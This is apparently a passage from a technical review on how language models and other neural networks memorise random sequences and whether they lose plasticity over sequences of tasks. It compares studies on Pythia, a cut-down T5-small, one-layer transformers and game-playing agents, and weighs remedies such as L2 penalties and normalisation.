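Measuring memorisation in bits is more sensitive. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) score a model as Morris and colleagues did, by how far its total loss on a random 64-token sequence falls below the 704 bits the sequence contains. A negative result counts as zero. Before any training on such sequences, the average loss per sequence was 1,068 bits for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1,958 bits for Pythia-70M. Pythia-70M's loss was about 31 bits per token, nearly twice that of guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens, because the model gave most of its probability to tokens that would be likely in ordinary text. Tan and colleagues call the excess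 over 704 bits a deficit, and a model has to remove it before its score can rise above zero. Two models can therefore start to score at different times just because their initial deficits differ.

The score is close to zero for sequences a model has never seen. The trained models scored less than 0.25 bits per sequence on 1,024 random sequences left out of training.

In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) make the same kind of correction for text that has patterns. They find the lowest loss a model reaches on a string when it trains only on other strings from the same language, and count only a further drop in loss as memorisation. For text with patterns, this strictly requires retraining the model without the string, although a similar unseen string can serve as a substitute. An evenly drawn random string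 requires no retraining, because other strings reveal only its alphabet. The lowest expected loss is therefore log₂(ℓ) bits per letter.

This rule doesn't hold for strings that contain repetition. Speicher and colleagues built 1,024-letter strings by repeating a shorter random one. Before training, accuracy was already about 1 − u/1,024, where u is the length of the repeated part, so it would be about 94% with a 64-letter part. The model can copy each letter from an earlier repetition in its input without having stored any of the string in its weights.

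A score can also be too strict. Studies of copyright and privacy often count a passage as memorised only if the model reproduces 50 tokens in a row. If errors fall at random, a model with 90% accuracy does this only 0.5% of the time (0.9^50), and one with 99% accuracy about 60% of the time. Pythia-1B scored essentially zero on such a measure until epoch 25, when it already predicted more than 90% of the letters correctly. In a plasticity test, this measure would make a slight difference in accuracy look like a complete failure to learn.

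### Memorising 16 or 32 strings in turn

Speicher and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on 16 or 32 random strings of 1,024 letters, one after another, for 50 epochs each. With the 26-letter alphabet, the model took 29 epochs to reach 99% accuracy on the first string and eight on the 16th.

Knowing the alphabet explains only part of the speed-up. In the single-string experiments, the guessing phase took Pythia-1B about eight epochs, which leaves roughly 21 of the 29 for memorising. The later string took eight epochs altogether, so even if the model skipped the guessing phase, it memorised about two and a half times as fast as before. The team also say the speed-up happens in the memorisation phase.

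The learning rate schedule may have slightly exaggerated the speed-up. Speicher and colleagues decreased the rate linearly to zero in most of their experiments, but do not specify a schedule for this one. If the rate fell linearly to zero over the 50 epochs of each string, it would have dropped to 42% of its initial value by epoch 29 of the first string. Adding up the rates over the epochs used gives a ratio of about 2.8 between the two strings, compared with 3.6 from counting epochs. If the rate instead fell once over the whole run, the later strings had a lower rate from the start, and the epoch counts understate the speed-up.

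The appendix repeats the experiment with other pretrained models and with untrained ones, and all of them got faster at memorising new strings. The untrained models matter most for judging plasticity, because only their first string measures what a fresh network can do. Pythia-1B's first string is a weaker baseline because the model had already been pretrained. But the first few strings can also improve an untrained network more, partly through changes that have little to do with memorising.

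One such change is in the scale of the outputs. Tan and colleagues trained adapters, which are small sets of new weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. On a randomly initialised model, the fixed output layer produced such small outputs that no token could get a probability above about 2%, and an adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. After they added a single trainable number that multiplied the outputs, it stored 3.23 bits per parameter. A fresh network that trains all its weights can learn a larger output scale without this addition, but doing so takes up part of its first task. Yu and Guth found a similar benefit from larger output weights in image networks.

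The model's accuracy on earlier strings fell as it memorised new ones, although it forgot later strings more slowly. Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, found more severe forgetting in Llama-3-8B. The model memorised 2,000 random pairs of eight-character keys and values perfectly, but after learning new pairs of the same kind, it could recall only 0.5% of the originals. They did not measure how quickly the model learned the second set, so their result is not evidence about its plasticity.

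A model that gets faster at memorising random strings can also get worse at predicting ordinary text. In separate runs on a single random string, Pythia-1B's loss on Wikipedia text rose from about 2.7 to 2.9, and Phi-2.7B's rose from about 2.4 to between 15 and 30. Both models could memorise the string. When most of the training data was ordinary text, the loss on Wikipedia text fell.

The main weakness of the sequential experiment is that it was short. At 50 updates per string, 16 strings take 800 updates and 32 take 1,600, while a single task in the format of Kumar and colleagues takes 30,000. Pythia-1B's learning rate was also low, at 0.00001, the same rate at which the normalised and regularised MLP of Lyle and colleagues (2024) kept learning through 200 labellings. An image network trained for only 1,600 updates would probably not have declined either, so the experiment is good evidence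 that memorisation speeds up early on, but it does little to show that language models won't lose learning ability later.

### Does pretraining itself make memorising harder?

Pretraining involves far more updates than any of these experiments, so damage might show up there. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) in effect tested this in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They took checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps of pretraining, and resumed pretraining from each with a few new 256-token sequences added to the data. In one version, they shuffled the tokens in these sequences, which removed nearly all predictable structure. The smaller model saw each sequence 40 times and the larger one 20 times.

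Models from later in pretraining reproduced longer stretches of the shuffled sequences, so memorisation of near-random text improved over this period. This is consistent with the finding that pretrained models memorise random strings faster than untrained ones.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Shuffling text preserves its token frequencies, so a later model may benefit from having already learned which tokens are common. Huang and colleagues also scored memorisation by the longest exact match, which magnifies small differences in accuracy.

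Pretraining evidently speeds up memorising without giving the model more room for random data. When Tan and colleagues attached the same adapters to a pretrained model and to a random one with a trainable output scale, most of the adapters on the random model stored 2 to 7% more data per parameter. They suggest this may be because the adapters must first override the pretrained model's confident predictions.

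### A small transformer that gets worse

Liu and Mou designed a test called Random Seq2Seq that applies the random-label idea to text. It has 5,120 examples, each with an input of 50 made-up words and a target of five such words, where every word is five random letters. The network has to learn which target belongs to which input. Each new task uses a new set of examples. The targets contain 5,120 × 25 = 128,000 random letters, or about 602,000 bits, 125 times as much as one of the 1,024-letter strings.

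To study plasticity loss, they restricted the network's capacity by keeping only the first block of the pretrained T5-small, explaining that transformers are powerful and the task is fairly simple. They report no result for the complete T5-small, so the experiment shows that a transformer can lose plasticity on random text, but not that an ordinary one does.

They scored the network by BLEU-2 on its training data, a measure borrowed from machine translation. It combines the share of words in the output that also occur in the target, p₁, with the share of neighbouring pairs that do, p₂:

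BLEU-2 = √(p₁ × p₂),

with a penalty for outputs that are too short. If the units are words and the network gets only the last of five wrong, p₁ is 4/5, p₂ is 3/4 and the score is 77%. If only the middle word is wrong, two of the four pairs are broken and the score is 63%. The same number of mistakes can thus give different scores, which makes BLEU-2 harder to convert into bits than plain accuracy.

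Without any remedy, training BLEU-2 fell over the sequence of tasks. Liu and Mou show this fall only as a curve, averaged over five runs. They don't give the scores or the number of tasks in the text, so it is hard to compare the size of the fall with the collapses in image networks.

The task was probably not too hard, since the same cut-down transformer did much better with Shrink and Perturb or spectral regularisation. The network probably also had enough capacity. If it kept one encoder block and one decoder block, it had about 7 million weights besides its embeddings. At 2 bits each, those weights could store about 15 million bits, and a task needs only 4% of that.

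### Why the two results can both be right

The table compares the two experiments, using the 26-letter strings for Pythia-1B.

| | Pythia-1B | Cut-down T5-small |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters to learn per task | 1,024 | 128,000 |
| Bits per task | 4,813 | About 602,000 |
| Updates per task | 50 | 72,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 at the start | 0.0001 |
| Score | Epochs needed for 99% accuracy | Training BLEU-2 |
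| Result over the sequence | Faster | Worse |

One Random Seq2Seq task takes 45 times as many updates as the whole run of 32 strings and uses a learning rate ten times as high. So Pythia-1B may have been in the early stage, also seen in image networks, where earlier practice helps more than it harms.

The other obvious explanation is size. Pythia-1B has over a hundred times as many parameters as the remaining block of T5-small and had far less to memorise. In the experiments of Lyle and colleagues (2022), the networks that improved were also those with the most parameters per image. Training Pythia-1B on thousands of strings, or the complete T5-small on Random Seq2Seq, would help separate the two explanations.

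The scores also differ, since time to 99% accuracy measures how fast the network learns, while training BLEU-2 measures how much it has learned. The tasks in Random Seq2Seq lasted 900 epochs, so the fall in BLEU-2 suggests a problem worse than a slight delay in learning.

### Few tests of this kind exist

Researchers often train transformers on random sequences, but seldom to test whether the models can still learn. Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, trained 19 pretrained models on random words and scrambled sentences. Given the first half of a sequence, the models completed it no better than chance after two exposures, but the best models did well after three. The sequences were short, and Orhan had tuned the learning rate and batch size for memory, which may be why three exposures were enough when Pythia-1B needed 29 epochs.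 The models never had to replace one random set with another.

Most of the newer experiments measure how much a model can store. Tan and colleagues measured how much private data an adapter could contain. *Parameter-efficient neural computing with programmable photonic meshes* (2026) also tests capacity, by training adapters on the language model Qwen3-0.6B to memorise 16 random sequences of 200 tokens. Either set-up could test plasticity if the experimenters kept training the same adapter on new sequences. Other work does track plasticity in language models but uses meaningful text. For example, *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) tests models on learning Vietnamese.

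Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) ran the clearest recent test with random sequences besides Random Seq2Seq, in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*. They trained transformers from scratch on a set of random bits, then replaced the whole set once. The networks memorised the new set faster than the old one.

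## How do transformers become faster at storing random sequences?

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the speed-up to the attention layers learning a general way to tell sequences apart, which still works when the sequences change. The MLP layers store the sequences themselves. Once the attention layers have learned to tell sequences apart, the transformer only has to store the new ones. The researchers call this meta-memorisation, by analogy with meta-learning, in which practice on many tasks makes a network better at similar ones.

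### A hundred thousand sequences of random bits

Nguyen and colleagues generated 100,000 sequences of 100 random bits each, or 10 million bits, and trained transformers from scratch to predict each bit from the ones before it. The sequences' frequencies followed Zipf's law, much as word frequencies do in ordinary text, so the kth most common sequence appeared in proportion to 1/k. The most common sequence made up about 8% of the training examples. In the longest runs it appeared roughly 4 million times, and the rarest about 42 times. The networks learned common sequences early and rare ones late, so a single run can show whether storing a sequence gets easier with practice.

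The larger design was a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer, trained for 200,000 updates. The smaller had one attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP and was trained for 80,000 updates. Both used Adam with a fixed learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 256 sequences.

A sequence counted as memorised once the network predicted 90% of its bits correctly. This threshold is strict because even a network with a perfect memory would score only 91 or 92% on a rare sequence. It would have to guess most of the opening bits, since it usually takes about 17 bits to identify one of the 100,000 sequences (2¹⁷ is about 131,000).

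The number of sequences a network could memorise grew in proportion to its number of parameters. At 100 bits per sequence, the one-layer models stored about 0.5 bits per parameter and the 12-layer models about 1. Other studies found higher figures. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024), a small two-layer transformer trained to recall a random number for each of 262,144 pairs of numbers stored 2.9 bits per parameter. The Zipf frequencies may explain some of the gap, since the rare sequences appeared only a few dozen times and transformers store less when each fact appears less often in training.

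### Later sequences needed fewer presentations

Rare sequences took longer to learn because they appeared less often, but they needed fewer presentations than common ones. The largest one-layer models memorised some rare sequences after only two presentations.

Two features of the design exaggerate this pattern. First, the most common sequence appeared about 21 times in every batch, but all the copies in a batch contribute to a single weight update, so counting presentations makes the most common sequences look harder to learn than they were. Second, a sequence that appears 42 times in the whole run can count as memorised only if 42 presentations are enough, so the count excludes any rare sequence that needed more.

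The data switch is a better test because it compares sequences of the same rank. After 40,000 updates, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all 100,000 sequences with new ones and continued training. Accuracy immediately fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start. This happened in both designs, for both common and rare sequences. Familiarity with the alphabet cannot explain the faster recovery, because knowing only that every symbol is a 0 or a 1 gives chance accuracy of 50%.

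The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new sequences after a single presentation. The probability of guessing at least 90 of 100 bits is below 1 in 10¹⁶, so luck is not a plausible explanation. However, these were the sequences memorised most quickly at their ranks, and others took more presentations.

Much larger language models did not memorise near-random text after one exposure. Huang and colleagues showed a shuffled 256-token passage once to Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which could then reproduce at most about five tokens in a row. Those models had trained on ordinary text, whereas the one-layer model had trained for 40,000 updates on only 100-bit sequences, so one-shot memorisation may require training on one particular kind of sequence.

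### How quickly the storage rate grows

Nguyen and colleagues derived a law for how fast storage accelerates from the falling number of presentations. Let r(t) be the number of bits that one presentation adds at time t, and R(t) the sum of r up to that time. They assumed that r depends only on how long the network has trained, and that the network loses nothing between presentations.

1. A sequence of rank k makes up a share p_k of the presentations, so by time t the network has stored about p_k R(t) bits of it. Memorisation is complete at the time τ_k when p_k R(τ_k) = 100.
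2. If frequency falls with rank as k^(−ρ), then R(τ_k) must grow as k^ρ.
3. If the number of presentations needed falls as k^(−α), then τ_k, which is that number divided by the frequency, grows as k^(ρ−α).
4. Writing k in terms of time gives R(t) ∝ t^(ρ/(ρ−α)).
5. The rate r is the slope of R, so its exponent is lower by one:

r(t) ∝ t^β, where β = α / (ρ − α).

If every sequence needed the same number of presentations, α would be zero and the rate would stay constant. Under Zipf's law, ρ is 1. The table uses the fitted values of α to compare sequences of rank 1,000 with those of rank 10.

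| | 12-layer models | One-layer models |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted α | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Presentations needed at rank 1,000 | 25 times fewer | 50 times fewer |
| Training time until memorised at rank 1,000 | 4 times longer | 2 times longer |
| β | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| Effect of doubling the training time on r | 5 times faster | 51 times faster |

The exponent β is much less certain than α. Because α is close to 1, the denominator is small, and raising α from 0.8 to 0.9 raises β from 4 to 9. Any distortion in the count of presentations therefore has a large effect on β. The acceleration has to stop eventually, since one presentation cannot add more than the 100 bits a sequence contains.

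Within each design, the same value of α fitted models of every size, but larger models followed the law to higher ranks before the number of presentations stopped falling. Larger models therefore end up memorising faster because they keep accelerating for longer, not because their rate follows a steeper curve.

### What attention learns and what the MLP stores

An attention layer has several heads. At each position, a head gives the current and earlier positions weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of their contents. The MLP then works on each position separately, so it can get information about earlier bits only through attention. To predict the next bit of a memorised sequence, the MLP needs enough earlier bits to identify the sequence.

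Nguyen and colleagues looked for the stored sequences by swapping parts of a one-layer model between two checkpoints. They saved the first just before the data switch and the second 40,000 updates later, when the model had forgotten the first set of sequences. They then combined the later attention weights with the earlier MLP weights. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the first set better than chance. The old MLP must have contained information about those sequences, and the new attention layer must have given it inputs close enough to the original ones to use that information. Because recall was only better than chance, the experiment does not show that attention had stayed the same.

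They also tested whether each part's output identified the sequence. Every 1,000 updates, they gave the model 1,000 new sequences, recorded activity at 25 positions, and trained a linear classifier to tell from this activity which sequence the model was reading. With attention outputs, the classifier soon exceeded 80% accuracy and kept improving. No classifier could average more than about 90% across all the positions, because the first few come too early to separate 1,000 sequences. With MLP outputs, accuracy levelled off well below 50% and then declined, as one would expect if the MLP turns information about the sequence into a prediction of a single bit.

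The attention weights show how such a code could work for any sequence. In a model with 16 heads, each head attended mostly to a fixed set of positions, however far the sequence had progressed, so the MLP received much the same description of a sequence at bit 60 as at bit 90. The positions were also the same in different sequences, so they did not depend on what the model had memorised.

To test whether this code speeds up learning, Nguyen and colleagues copied the model every 50 updates, froze the copy's attention weights and trained only its MLP on new sequences for up to 1,000 updates. Copies made later in training reached higher accuracy, as did copies of larger models. Accuracy was also higher when the classifier could identify sequences more easily from the attention outputs. But each copy started with a partly trained MLP, which may have become easier to train. Pairing the trained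 attention with a newly initialised MLP would have separated the two effects.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, came closer to that test using invented biographies. Their transformers first learned which birthplaces, employers and so on were common, then plateaued before learning facts about individuals. When the researchers trained a new model from scratch but replaced its attention patterns with those of a model that had passed this stage, the plateau disappeared. Patterns from very early in training were worse than untrained ones, so training does not improve attention steadily from the start. Because the biographies have regular sentence structure, some of the benefit may come from learning where names appear.

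Removing attention altogether is less informative. One-layer models with their attention weights set to zero failed to learn the sequences, but any such model would fail, because the MLP would have no earlier bits to work with. Zhong and Andreas tested whether a transformer can memorise with untrained middle layers. They left the attention and MLP weights at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings and the output layer. This transformer could find a value that appeared earlier in its input, but it memorised only 4.5% of the random pairs, compared with 80.5% for a fully trained one. It had fewer weights to train, but even per trained parameter it stored only a seventh as much. Because the attention and MLP layers were both frozen, the result does not show which matters more for storage.

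### A memory that needs no practice at storing

Nguyen and colleagues also built a simplified model that stores sequences perfectly from the beginning. It keeps exact copies of the last M sequences in a queue, and new ones push out the oldest. Training changes only how the model looks sequences up.

Each stored sequence χ_μ gets a short key, Bχ_μ, with one number per attention head. When the model has read the first n bits of a sequence, written as ζ₁ to ζ_n, it computes a query q, also with one number per head. Each number is a weighted average of the bits read so far. The model then gives each stored sequence the probability

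π_μ = exp(η q · Bχ_μ) / Σ_ν exp(η q · Bχ_ν),

where η sets how strongly it favours the best match and the sum runs over all the stored sequences. To predict the next bit, it adds up the probabilities of the stored sequences that have a 1 in that position. Training adjusts the attention weights and the matrix B.

In the simulations, the queue held 3,000 sequences of 50 bits, and each set contained 500 different sequences. When a new set replaced the old one, accuracy dropped and then recovered faster than it had risen at the start of training. Models with more heads recovered faster, which makes sense because a query made of more numbers can separate more sequences.

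In a second version, Nguyen and colleagues trained the model to identify the right sequence instead of the next bit, and froze the attention weights and B after switching to a new set of sequences. The model was about as accurate on the new set as on the old one, so the lookup code worked for sequences it had never been trained on.

The simplified model shows that better lookup can produce meta-memorisation on its own. It cannot show that this happens in a transformer, because its design assumes that lookup and storage are separate. A real MLP has to store sequences by gradient descent, which can become harder as weights grow or units stop responding. The model stores them in a queue instead, so its storage cannot lose plasticity however many times the sequences change.

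### Does the same explanation fit Pythia?

Pythia-1B also memorised later strings faster, but its attention layers probably encode them differently. Heads that read fixed positions are useful when every sequence starts at the same place. Speicher and colleagues found that pretrained Pythia, Phi and Llama 2 models could usually recall a letter from the few letters just before it. The rest of the input could change in length, as long as some of it remained and it had the same mix of letters. GPT-2 and OPT, two older families that number positions from the start of the input, did much worse when the letters' positions changed.

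Untrained models could not recall letters from such short runs, so pretraining may teach a model to use the most recent tokens. This would give it part of a reusable lookup code before it sees any random strings, which could help explain why pretrained models memorise them faster. Speicher and colleagues did not test which layers changed as Pythia-1B got faster, and they leave open why it did.

### Why one sequence experiment found a decline

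The table sets the two experiments that found a speed-up beside Random Seq2Seq, in which a transformer got worse at memorising random text.

| | Pythia-1B | Largest one-layer model | Cut-down T5-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Speicher and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Liu and Mou |
| Switches | 15 or 31 | 1 | Repeated, number not stated |
| Parameters | About 1 billion | 57 million | About 7 million, besides embeddings |
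| Pretrained | Yes | No | Yes, then cut to one block |
| Updates before each switch | 50 | 40,000 | 72,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 at the start | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Bits to store per parameter | 0.000005 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Learning of new sequences | Faster | Faster | Worse |

The one-layer model had about twice as many bits to store per parameter as the cut-down T5-small and trained at ten times the learning rate, yet it got faster. So neither a heavy storage load nor a high learning rate is enough to cause a decline after one switch. Pretraining doesn't explain the difference either, because the one-layer model and the untrained models tested by Speicher and colleagues got faster without it, while the pretrained T5-small got worse. However, removing most of a pretrained model's layers may leave weights that are a poor starting point.

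The number of task switches remains a strong candidate explanation. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on the same 32,768 tokens of Shakespeare's *The Tempest* 500 times, randomly rearranging the vocabulary each time. With Adam and no remedy for plasticity loss, the model's final loss was about 0.15 on the first few tasks but about 3.0 on the last 50, a decline that an experiment with a single switch would have missed.

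In the same study, as the transformer declined over hundreds of tasks, its attention weights grew and its heads concentrated on fewer and fewer positions. A head that reads only one or two positions passes on very little information that could identify a sequence. Resetting inactive MLP units did not prevent the decline, but an L2 penalty applied only to the attention weights did. With this penalty, the average loss fell from 0.187 on the first 50 tasks to 0.109 on the last 50, so the network improved with practice.

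Rearranging a vocabulary keeps the text's structure, so it is more like swapping whole classes than drawing random labels, and attention may have more to reuse in this test than with random strings. The result shows that damaged attention can turn a speed-up into a decline, but it doesn't show that this happened to T5-small.

The same network can also improve at first and decline later. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, a model with 53 million non-embedding parameters became slightly better at learning Vietnamese over its first seven cycles of training on eight other languages, then got worse. If random strings have the same effect, training of the one-layer model, like that of Pythia-1B, may have ended while the model was still improving.

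T5-small's size and overtraining are the other main possible explanations. It was by far the smallest of the three networks, and Nguyen and colleagues found that larger models kept accelerating for longer. T5-small also trained on each set of examples 900 times, and in the early tasks it probably continued long after memorising most of them. Adam may therefore have taken oversized steps after each switch to a new set. The one-layer model was less likely to overtrain on its whole set, because after 40,000 updates it had seen the rarest sequences only eight or nine times.

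### Separating the explanations

None of these studies varies the number of switches, model size, pretraining, storage load and learning rate separately. The one-layer transformer would be a good place to start, because it is small and its attention and MLP are easy to swap. An experimenter could replace its sequences several hundred times, showing each sequence equally often, and compare how many presentations it and a fresh network need to memorise each new set.

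Further runs would separately vary the network's width, the number of sequences in a set, the learning rate, and whether the network had first trained on ordinary text. Two networks could also receive the same total number of updates, with new sequences every 1,000 updates for one and every 40,000 for the other, to separate the effect of switching from that of long training. The first network should decline sooner if the number of switches matters more, and the second if overtraining on memorised sequences does.

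As with image networks, swapping layers with a fresh network would show where any damage lies. If the old attention layer with a fresh MLP no longer learns new sequences faster than an entirely fresh network, the model has lost its lookup code. If a fresh attention layer with the old MLP learns more slowly than an entirely fresh network, the MLP has become worse at storing sequences.

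## Does the test predict learning on meaningful data?

The random-label test is an informative but unreliable guide to how well a network will learn from meaningful data. A network may pass the test by memorising new random labels easily but generalise badly from real ones, or it may fail the test because it can't memorise noise but still learn tasks that have a pattern. There are documented cases of the second outcome and of something closely related to the first.

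### Fast learning that generalises badly

Ash and Adams studied a closely related problem, warm-starting, in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019). They split training sets at random into two equal halves and trained networks on one half before adding the other. Residual networks and MLPs trained this way did consistently and significantly worse on unseen data than networks trained from scratch. The gap was larger when the first portion of data was smaller. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers and a loss with only one basin, was not significantly affected on any dataset.

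The two halves came from the same distribution and no label changed, so an abrupt task switch cannot explain the damage. The warm-started networks also converged faster than fresh ones, which suggests that they would have passed a test of trainability. But Ash and Adams did not give these networks random labels to memorise. The closest evidence comes from Maennel and colleagues, whose VGG16 network memorised random labels and then learned real ones faster than a fresh network, but ended with lower test accuracy.

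Later studies use warm-starting to separate the two aspects of plasticity. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) first trains networks on small subsets with noisy labels, then on the full dataset with clean labels. This imitates reinforcement learning, where an agent's early data are scarce and its early targets unreliable. Networks that start on 10% of the data train on it for 1,000 epochs instead of 100, so that every network gets the same number of updates.

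*Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on 10% of the data for 1,000 epochs and then on all of it. Dropout raised the network's final accuracy by 10.9 percentage points, but it also raised the accuracy of a network trained from scratch by 10.1 points. The gap between the two hardly changed, so dropout seems to have improved generalisation without restoring much plasticity. Dropout would probably have done badly on a random-label test, since Arpit and colleagues found that it makes noise harder to fit.

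According to *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025), the relationship between trainability (a network's ability to update its weights usefully) and generalisation "remains unsettled". On this view, a network needs trainability to adapt to new data, but a trainable network may still fail to carry what it learns over to new conditions. However, random labels are an unusually demanding test of trainability, and a network can fail to memorise them without failing at anything else.

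### Failing on noise but learning a pattern

Lyle and colleagues (2024) found such a case when they varied the depth of their image networks but kept the learning rate they had chosen for four layers. On class-shuffled tasks, networks with up to 12 layers did better than shallower ones. On random labels, the deeper networks had more difficulty even with the first labelling and then lost plasticity faster. Choosing a depth by random-label score would therefore have given a network too shallow for the class-shuffled tasks. Retuning the learning rate for each depth might have removed some of the conflict.

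The difference makes sense because a network has to tell similar images apart to memorise random labels, but mostly doesn't have to for class-shuffled tasks. This also explains how one of Nakatsuka and Kubo's networks could keep learning to distinguish pairs of ImageNet classes when nearly half the units in its last hidden layer were dead.

### How far accuracy falls on structured tasks

Networks also decline on meaningful tasks. Dohare and colleagues built Continual ImageNet, a sequence of 2,000 tasks that each involve telling two ImageNet classes apart. They trained a convolutional network on 1,200 images per task for 250 epochs, then tested it on 200 others. Its accuracy improved at first in some settings, then fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, which is about as accurate as a linear network.

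This decline is much slower than the collapses on random labels. At 12 updates per epoch, the run took 6 million updates, four times as many as a 50-task chain in the format of Kumar and colleagues, where several networks fell to chance. The comparison is loose because Dohare and colleagues used SGD with momentum and reset the output weights to zero at every switch, so no damage in the last layer carried over to the next task. The floor also differs, because a network whose hidden layers could provide only linear features could still score about 77% on two classes of photographs, but such features would help little with random labels on a large image set.

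Dohare and colleagues measured accuracy on unseen images, so the drop in accuracy could reflect lost trainability, worse generalisation or both. Their result shows that long training can harm learning on real photographs, but it does not show that a random-label test would have detected the same problem.

### Do remedies keep their ranking?

If the test is a good guide, remedies that work on random labels should also work on structured tasks. Kumar and colleagues tried the same methods on both, so their results can be compared directly. Besides random labels and Permuted MNIST, they used a shorter version of Continual ImageNet and 5+1 CIFAR, which alternates between hard tasks, with images from five CIFAR-100 classes, and easy tasks, with images from a single class. Only the hard tasks count towards the score. The table shows their results with Adam.

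| Remedy | Random labels | Permuted MNIST | Continual ImageNet | 5+1 CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Large loss of plasticity | No loss | No loss | Poor |
| L2 Init | Kept its plasticity | Kept its plasticity | Kept its plasticity | Best of all methods |
| Concatenated ReLU | Some loss, high accuracy | High accuracy | High accuracy | Lost plasticity completely |
| Shrink and Perturb | Less loss, but below L2 Init | Less loss, but below L2 Init | Less loss, but below L2 Init | Less loss, but below L2 Init |

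The table shows both errors. An experimenter relying on the random-label score would have rejected L2, which worked perfectly on two of the three structured sequences, and chosen concatenated ReLU, which failed completely on 5+1 CIFAR. In 5+1 CIFAR, a network can solve an easy task by giving the same answer to every image, and the weights of the concatenated-ReLU network grew very large. Every labelling in a random-label chain is equally hard, so these chains never include such a task and cannot reveal this weakness.

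Noise may not be the only reason L2 failed on random labels. The random-label chains lasted 1.5 million updates, compared with 312,500 for Permuted MNIST and 60,000 for Continual ImageNet, so L2 had far longer to fail. The optimiser also matters. With plain SGD, L2 did not preserve plasticity on Permuted MNIST either, so the results on that sequence and on random MNIST labels no longer conflicted. Concatenated ReLU is the stronger example of a misleading score because it collapsed on 5+1 CIFAR within only 23,400 updates.

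Dohare and colleagues compared treatments on their own version of Permuted MNIST, with 60,000 images per task. After 800 tasks, only L2 regularisation and Shrink and Perturb performed better than an untreated network, and Shrink and Perturb hardly declined at all. Adam made the decline worse, which is consistent with the collapses on random labels. Normalisation is part of one of the most successful treatments for random labels, but here an online version of batch normalisation also ended below the untreated network.

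Other studies found more agreement between results on random labels and results on meaningful data. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, the methods that did best on random labels, including AdamO, also did best on rearranged pixels and on class-shuffled CIFAR-100, where the score was accuracy on held-out images. They led by less on the class-shuffled task because most methods were close to the best possible score.

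Liu and Mou provide the closest comparison for text. As well as Random Seq2Seq, they trained the cut-down T5-small on a sequence of random ciphers on pairs of neighbouring symbols. A cipher has rules, so they could test the network on text it had not seen. Without a remedy, its BLEU-2 score on unseen text fell to 20% after 50 tasks. ReDo and L2 did not prevent the fall, but spectral regularisation and Shrink and Perturb did, as on random text. The last two had given erratic results on images. At least in this study, the remedies ranked the same on random and structured text within one transformer, but the ranking did not carry over from transformers to image networks. A random test may therefore be most useful when run on the architecture that will learn the real task.

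### Game-playing agents

Reinforcement learning offers a check outside artificial task sequences, because an agent's targets change naturally as it improves. Lyle and colleagues (2022) trained three kinds of agent (DQN, QR-DQN and Rainbow) on five Atari games for 50 million frames. They saved each network every million frames and trained the saved copies to reproduce the outputs of a newly initialised random network. Each copy received 10,000 updates, in batches of 32 game states. With five runs per agent and ten random targets per copy, each average covers 50 trials.

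In most games, later copies fitted the random targets modestly worse than earlier ones. So ordinary training on a game, without random labels, can reduce a network's ability to fit arbitrary targets. But the states came from each agent's own recent play, and a later agent may visit states that are harder to tell apart. Testing every copy on the same fixed set of states would have ruled out this explanation. The random targets were also smooth functions, which take less memorisation than independent labels.

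It is harder to tell whether this decline makes an agent play worse. The random-target score also fell in games with frequent rewards, where agents kept learning. Lyle and colleagues found a clearer relationship between game scores and feature rank. In games where Rainbow did not exceed human performance, agents with a low feature rank scored less than half as well as an average human, while those with a high rank tended to do better. In a version of Pong, one agent learned the game only after its feature rank had recovered. But a high rank did not guarantee success, because an agent also has to explore and work out which actions earned its rewards.

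An intervention called InFeR gives stronger evidence. It adds ten extra outputs to the network and trains them to stay at 100 times their initial values, which preserves some of the features a fresh network has. InFeR reduced the error on a sequence of random MNIST targets. It also improved Rainbow's overall performance across 57 Atari games, with the largest gains where Rainbow had struggled. Double DQN, a simpler agent, never earned a reward in *Montezuma's Revenge* without InFeR, but overtook ordinary Rainbow late in training when InFeR was added.

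InFeR slowed learning in some other games, including *Asteroids*. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced, removed or reversed this harm, which suggests that the extra outputs had been using capacity the network needed. Giving the agent fixed random features did not help, so InFeR must have worked by changing how the earlier layers learned. A treatment that preserves the ability to fit random targets can therefore improve performance on some real tasks, but not all.

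### Normalisation and weight decay beyond random labels

The combination of layer normalisation and an L2 penalty, which let MLPs memorise 200 random labellings, only partly carried over to meaningful data. Lyle and colleagues (2024) added layer normalisation to two agents, Rainbow and C51, and found consistent but modest gains across the 57 Atari games. Layer normalisation also helped on almost every simulated robot task they tried, most of all in controlling a humanoid. Not all of these gains are evidence about plasticity, because normalisation also speeds up learning within a single task.

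The L2 penalty did not help on Atari, and most strengths interfered with learning. A strength of 0.0000001, a hundredth of the one used for random labels, slightly slowed weight growth in the game *Seaquest* without doing harm. The weights there were several orders of magnitude smaller than those that had caused trouble in the image experiments. Memorising a series of random labellings evidently makes the weights grow much more than learning this game does, so the test can make weight decay look more necessary than it is.

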